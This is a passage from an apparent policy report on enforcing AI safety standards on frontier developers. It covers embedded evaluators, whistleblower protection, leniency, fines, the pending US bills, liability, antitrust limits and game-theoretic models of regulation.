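Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large American banks, but the comparison leaves out the examiners' legal powers. A bank cannot choose its examiners, refuse them its records or send them away. Many banks pay compulsory fees for their supervision, but an examiner's salary does not depend on pleasing a particular bank. The Gujarat experiment similarly separated paying auditors from choosing them.

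Examiners can identify problems but fail to get them fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of its supervision of the bank. The Fed's examiners had identified serious weaknesses but did not make the bank correct them in time.

AI developers face no comparable examination in the United States. Under the June 2026 executive order, officials may test a model before release if the company submits it, but these tests show little about how the company trains the model or uses it internally. A government that buys AI models and wants its companies to beat China's might also prefer not to find a breach, much as Russia's sports ministry preferred not to find doping. Several inspectors with different interests would reduce that risk. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support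 embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence.

### Protection for employees who report

Employees can notice breaches that no inspector thought to look for, as the engineers at Peach Bottom and the insiders in Russian sport did, but they risk their careers by reporting them. California's SB 53, the law that requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, forbids retaliation against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally and keep them informed of the company's response.

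The protection has two important gaps. It covers only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who discovers a breach may not qualify. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, but it does not list journalists or outside evaluators.

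The law also gives limited help to someone who reports a breach of a purely voluntary promise. An employee who found that a company had misled its auditor under the White House accord would have to show that this broke the law or created a catastrophic danger. It could break the law if, for instance, the company's published framework contained the same promise. Companies could close this gap by copying their voluntary promises into their legal frameworks, but Anthropic left some of its more detailed promises out.

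### Leniency for the first to report

Competition authorities encourage reports by offering leniency. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised not to prosecute the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses before an investigation begins. Each member then has to worry that another will confess first.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, studied 20 years of American cartel cases from before and after the change in leniency policy. The number of cartels discovered rose at first and later fell below its old level, as expected if leniency exposes existing cartels and then discourages new ones. Miller fitted a model to these figures and estimated that leniency raised the detection rate by 62 percent and cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59 percent. Both estimates depend on the model because nobody can count undetected cartels.

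Most breaches of a safety standard would involve one company rather than a cartel, but several people inside it would usually know. Suppose two managers hid a failed test. Each would lose 10 if anyone exposed it, and an inspector has a 10 percent chance of doing so. A manager who reports the breach loses 3 through damage to their career. Without leniency, they also lose the 10, so neither manager will report. If the first to report is spared the loss of 10, a manager is better off reporting once they think the other is more than 22 percent likely to report. Distrust between the two then makes the breach harder to hide.

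A company could also receive a reduced fine for reporting its own breach, as long as that fine exceeds what it gained from the breach. In the example of the six developers, a lone defector gains 3.25. With a fine of 16 and a 25 percent chance of detection, a defector that stays silent would pay 4 on average. A reduced fine of 3.5 would therefore give it a reason to confess while keeping defection unprofitable. If the reduced fine were only 2, developers could profit by defecting and then confessing.

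### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Leniency cannot help an employee who did nothing wrong but fears dismissal for speaking out. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that the researchers had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

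The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three wrote that OpenAI's messages to staff about the dismissals may have discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company needs to control sensitive information, and an employee can mishandle it while raising a legitimate concern. But even if OpenAI acted properly, colleagues who are unsure what they are allowed to share may say nothing to an evaluator. The list of pre-approved employees that OpenAI introduced in November makes this clearer for the people on it, but gives everyone else a reason to avoid the evaluators. A safer rule would let any employee speak privately to an embedded evaluator about a suspected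 breach, and would make the evaluator, rather than the employee, responsible for protecting the company's secrets.

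## Penalties and incentives to join for AI developers

An auditor's finding or an employee's report deters a developer only if it leads to something the developer wants to avoid. Any design therefore has to deter both concealed defection and leaving. A law deters leaving better than a pledge does, because a company can escape a law only by giving up a market or staying below the size at which the law applies.

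### Fines under existing laws

Three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have enacted laws on frontier AI that deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The fines in California and New York are far smaller than those in the EU's AI Act:

| Law | Maximum fine | What can trigger it | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
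| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Breaking one's own published framework, failing to publish one, failing to report an incident, misleading statements | State attorney general, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Similar failures | State attorney general, from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Intentional or negligent breach of the Act's duties, refusing information or access | European Commission, since August 2026 |

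SB 53 covers concealed defection directly, but a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer can therefore defect openly and legally by weakening its policy. In the EU, the AI Act itself sets the duties, so a developer cannot reduce them by rewriting its framework.

These laws have little enforcement record so far. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. The Commission has had the power to fine general-purpose model developers for only four months, and New York's law has not taken effect.

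### Comparing fines with a month's head start

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $30 billion skips required tests and releases a model a month early. If the model raises revenue by 10 percent that month, and 40 percent of the extra revenue is profit, the developer gains $100 million.

The next table compares this gain with the largest fine for a breach lasting 30 days. It includes two fines from the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress. The bill would set a maximum fine of $1 million a day for breaking its rules on transparency and audits (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) and $10 million a day for defying an emergency order (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

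| Law | Largest fine | Detection probability needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, one violation | $1 million | Even certain detection would not deter |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary breach | $30 million | Even certain detection would not deter |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $300 million | 33% |
| EU AI Act | $900 million | 11% |

California could count several violations in one release, but even if it caught every breach, it would have to prove 100 violations to cancel the developer's gain. A large developer probably worries more about bad publicity and lawsuits than about the fine.

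The EU's maximum fine is enough to deter a breach in this example, but not if the developer's lead lasts longer. If the extra profit continued for six months, the gain would be $600 million and the probability of detection would have to reach 67 percent. The maximum grows with the company's revenue, but 3 percent of annual revenue is about 11 days' revenue, so a developer that expected to make more than that from a breach would not be deterred even if it was sure to be caught.

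### The bills before Congress

Congress had passed none of the main frontier AI bills by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, and *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that it became a bill in only seven weeks. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it without its original Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Rep. Sara Jacobs' office announced a rival, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced another, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

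Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in other ways:

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
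| Condition for release | The model meets government safety standards | The government approves the model | No binding federal safety standards |
| Backing | Two Democrats and a Republican | Democratic sponsor | Democratic sponsor |

The July text of the FRONTIER Act shows in detail how such a law might catch concealed defection. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation and give it unredacted records and access to staff. At least every six months, the organisation would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The report would have to describe any limits on the organisation's access. These terms are much stronger than those OpenAI gave its embedded evaluators. But the developer would still choose its own inspector, as the polluting factories in Gujarat did, so the law's effectiveness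 would depend heavily on whether the government revoked the licences of lenient inspectors.

The same text bars a large developer from building or running a frontier model without registering. The specific fine for doing so is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which the developer in the example would earn back in a few hours. The attorney general could also seek a court order to comply, which would be a much better deterrent.

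Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the July bill would have overridden state laws immediately, while the market in private inspectors would take years to build. The revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws. Delay remains a problem for the SAFE AI Act because most of its rules would take effect only after 18 months. That is many times longer than OpenAI took to release Astra after its first warning.

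The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would let the government limit the pace of development. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. This would solve the participation problem that stopped Anthropic from promising to pause alone, at least among companies subject to American law.

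### Blocking a release

A block takes away the head start itself, so the regulator doesn't need to know what a month's lead is worth. If a month of delay hurts a developer as much as a month of lead helps it, a block of more than four months would deter a developer that stood to gain one month and had a 25 percent chance of being caught.

Such an order does as much damage when it is mistaken. In the example, a compliant developer blocked for a month would lose $100 million and might never regain the customers it lost. The July FRONTIER Act would therefore let a developer demand a quick hearing, at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Deliberately defying an order would be a crime.

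Lawmakers and companies disagree about how dangerous a model must be before the government may stop it:

- A bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
- Senate negotiators have discussed a power to block unsafe models together with a duty of care, a general legal duty to avoid causing harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their draft would override state AI laws.
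- A confidential draft that Anthropic sent to lawmakers would allow a block only if a model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies", but *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. A high threshold for stopping a release protects developers from mistaken orders, but it also makes the power useless against most breaches of a safety standard. Skipping a test adds a small, uncertain risk, so the government could rarely show that the model threatened 50 people.

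A power that applies only to public releases would also leave out models that a company uses internally. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use too.

### Liability and insurance

A company that causes harm may have to pay damages whether or not it signed a standard, so leaving one does not reduce its liability. Lawsuits can also expose concealed defection, because courts can order a company to hand over its internal emails. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would cover an incident like the Hugging Face hack.

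Liability deters too little when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. Suppose skipping safety tests lets a developer release a month early and gain $100 million, but adds a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster that does $100 billion of damage. If the developer could pay for all the damage, its expected cost would be $100 million, which cancels the gain. But if it would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion, its expected cost is only $20 million, and it gains by skipping the tests.

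The effect of liability also depends on how the law is worded. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a federal blueprint that uses liability for severe harms as its backstop. The institute thinks this liability is what would give the blueprint's other duties consequences, but objects that the blueprint includes it only as a single principle, which someone still has to turn into a workable standard.

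American nuclear plants must carry insurance, and a similar requirement could make AI developers pay for risk before an accident. Insurers might inspect developers and charge careless ones more. However, they would have no history of large AI disasters from which to calculate premiums, and in late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies. If insurance were voluntary, the developers most in need of inspection could decline to buy it.

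### Government contracts

A government can require its suppliers to follow a safety standard, which turns a voluntary promise into a contract term. Under the US False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss plus penalties. An employee who exposes the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. A contract that made payment depend on certified safety tests would therefore give insiders a strong reason to report a skipped test.

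Government contracts do less to stop a developer from leaving, because the developer can give them up. Losing them would deter it only if the loss exceeded what it saved by dropping the standard, and most developers earn far more from private customers.

The blueprint that the Institute for Security and Technology examines would require AI developers to undergo an assessment before selling to the government. The institute points out that this requirement would have force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry. The government also has its own interests as a buyer, and the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic showed that it can use its purchasing power to weaken a standard as easily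 as to support it.

### Chips and cloud computing

Every frontier developer needs advanced chips, either its own or rented from a cloud provider. A government could make access to these chips depend on complying with a safety standard, so a developer that refused to join would lose far more than it saved. Cloud providers could also report unusually large training runs, which would help uncover runs that developers had concealed.

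This lever weakens as developers find other suppliers. Google designs its own chips, and Chinese companies can buy from Huawei. Others may get around the controls. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through the company Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang said he had been unaware of the diversion.

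Chinese developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to reach:

| Lever | American developer that never signed | Chinese developer of open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fines | Yes, if it is large enough | The EU's rules apply if it offers models there, but a fine is hard to collect if it has no assets there |
| Blocked release | Yes | Can keep a model off American cloud services, but cannot recall copies |
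| Liability | Yes | Mainly through companies that use the model |
| Government contracts | Only if it wants them | Only by barring suppliers from using its models |
| Chips and cloud computing | Yes | Partly, until it has enough Chinese chips |

Governments can act against the businesses that host or use these models, since those businesses do have assets within reach. A bank or hospital that had to prove its model had passed certain tests would stop using one that hadn't. This would give the developer a commercial reason to get its models tested, but it would not stop a criminal from using a downloaded copy.

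### An industry body with a government above it

A government can require firms to join an industry body, as the United States does with securities brokers. Most firms that buy and sell securities for the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by its members. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

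A membership body for AI developers could deter them from leaving if the law barred non-members from selling frontier models. It could also hire specialists at industry salaries and update its rules faster than Congress can. The Frontier Model Forum might be a starting point, but today any company can ignore it.

FINRA's record of detecting concealed defection is mixed. It inspected Bernard Madoff's and Allen Stanford's brokerage firms for years without uncovering their huge frauds. An AI body would also be more vulnerable to pressure from its members. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, and no single one pays for much of its budget, but if six developers funded an AI body, each could threaten to withdraw a large share of its funding. Compulsory fees and a board drawn mostly from outside the industry would help.

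The power to expel a member also needs a check. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body would be using government power without government supervision. An AI standards body that could shut out a developer would face the same legal challenge, and far more money would be at stake.

### What antitrust law forbids

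Antitrust law limits what rivals can agree to without a government's help. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their damages. If six developers agreed to postpone their next models by three months, the delay would reduce competition, and customers might well sue.

Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. An American association of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because companies cannot justify restricting competition by claiming that competition is harmful. AI developers would be making a similar claim if they defended limits on competition by saying that racing was unsafe.

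Excluding a company is also legally risky. The New York Stock Exchange once had its members cut their private telephone lines to two Texas securities firms without telling the firms why or giving them a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled in 1963 that this broke antitrust law, and stressed that the SEC had no power to review the decision. If AI developers and Nvidia agreed to deny chips to a rival that had broken the White House accord, they could face the same objection.

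Competition law's limits on agreements between companies also protect safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. A shared AI standard could likewise become an agreement to do no more than the minimum.

Developers can still publish their own policies, lobby together and share research on testing. This helps explain the appeal of competitor-contingent commitments, which let each company respond to its rivals without making an agreement with them.

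Lawmakers have proposed some narrow antitrust exemptions for sharing information about security threats, which is much easier to excuse than an agreement to delay a product. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a provision that would let companies keep sharing information about cyber threats until 2035 without raising antitrust concerns. A bipartisan bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks would let developers share information about AI security threats and coordinate their responses, with safeguards against anti-competitive behaviour (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026).

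A joint delay would need broader protection. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to sue, but private plaintiffs can still do so. The Defense Production Act, a law for national emergencies and defence needs, goes further by giving companies a defence in court if they act under a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. Federal officials used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to let suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. If the government ordered the delay, as the SAFE AI Act would allow, companies would not need an agreement with each other.

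### Three models of how enforcement can backfire

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, warn against punishing every developer that takes risks. Their model resembles the two-company race in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, where an unsafe developer moves faster but may lose everything. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, their formulas divide races into three kinds:

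| Chance that an unsafe winner loses everything | What developers end up doing | What would earn them most in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe development | Safe development |
| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development |

Only races in the middle range need a penalty. Punishing all unsafe work also stops developers from taking worthwhile risks in the lowest range. A regulator may not know which range a race falls in.

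Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to promise safe conduct. If both promise, a developer that breaks its promise is slowed down. If either refuses, nobody is punished, and a developer that was willing to promise also develops unsafely. Developers have a reason to join because refusing means losing a rival's restraint. The researchers find that this arrangement produces more safety in the middle range than punishment alone, without suppressing useful risk-taking in the lowest range.

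This result depends on the model's assumption that an accident destroys only the careless developer's own winnings, which is why a 30 percent chance of disaster can count as worth taking. If the disaster also killed bystanders, the lowest range would shrink or disappear, and the case for leaving non-members alone would weaken or disappear with it. The model also assumes that a developer sees any breach by its partner after each round. The model's case for treating a broken promise more harshly than a refusal is stronger for modest risks than for catastrophic ones.

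*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a "regulatory market", in which governments set safety targets and AI companies must hire private regulators to show that they meet them. It studies who should reward these regulators, which would be similar to the verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act.

Paying such a regulator a bounty for each breach it catches does not keep it careful. Suppose careful inspection costs the regulator 1 more than a cursory check, and the bounty is 2. When companies see that the regulator is careful, they comply, so it earns no bounties and ends up 1 worse off than a regulator that makes only cursory checks. Regulators therefore stop being careful, and companies stop complying.

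Bova and colleagues recommend paying the regulator every time unless the government finds that it missed a breach it should have caught. A careful regulator receives 2 and keeps 1 after its costs. A cursory one also receives 2, but forfeits it when a missed breach comes to light. In this example, a careful regulator earns more than a cursory one only if more than half of all missed breaches come to light. The government must therefore be able to check its inspectors' work, as in the Gujarat experiment. Companies must also be able to tell a careful regulator from a cursory one before they decide whether to comply.

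*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a rule can reduce safety if it applies to the wrong company. It considers a case in which one company builds a general-purpose model and a specialist, such as a maker of medical software, adapts it. Both can spend money on safety, and they share revenue that rises with the safety of the finished product.

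In a simple example using their formulas, each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, which the model's developer and the specialist split equally, and adding *x* units costs a company *x*². Without regulation, each company adds 1 unit, so the product has a safety level of 2. If the government requires the specialist to bring the product to 1.8, the developer adds nothing, knowing that the specialist must supply all 1.8 units. The developer's profit rises from 3 to 3.6, the specialist's falls from 3 to 0.36, and safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

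If the developer also had to add at least 1.2 units, the specialist would add another 1 and safety would rise to 2.2. Together, the two companies would earn 6.36, compared with 6 without regulation. Each company gains from the other's safety work but would not do as much of it voluntarily, so a well-placed rule can leave both better off.

The mechanism requires that the specialist can make up for safety work the developer left out. A hospital software company may be able to filter out bad medical advice, but it cannot protect weights a thief has already copied from the developer. The result is therefore a warning about laws that regulate only the uses of AI. The three federal bills and California's law apply to model developers, so the result gives no reason to expect them to backfire.

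### What voluntary standards can do better

The White House accord will reach its first deadlines about three months after signature, which is faster than any American statute would move. A voluntary standard can also cover a danger discovered last month, and most of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for law because AI changes too fast for detailed legal rules to keep up.

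Voluntary standards have also supplied much of the content of later laws. California, for example, turned the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework into a legal duty. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus around such rules, even though the US federal government has opposed state regulation. Companies that try out a rule first can show lawmakers that it is workable and what it costs. But lawmakers may then copy only what companies were already willing to do, which may be why these laws require a framework but set no minimum level of safety for models.

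A widely followed standard can increase the legal risk for defectors even if no legislature adopts it. Under American law, a company is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable company would, and courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of what is reasonable. If five developers test whether each of their models can help someone make biological weapons and a sixth doesn't, a victim suing the sixth can cite the others' testing as evidence of negligence. Defecting therefore becomes riskier as compliance spreads, which is the opposite of premise 2. The same risk applies equally to a developer that never joined.

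A company that follows common practice can still be liable if its industry's standards are too low. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried them, but the court ruled that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. AI developers therefore can't be sure that agreeing on an easy standard will protect them from liability. They may still hesitate to write a demanding one, since any promise they fail to keep could help someone sue them.
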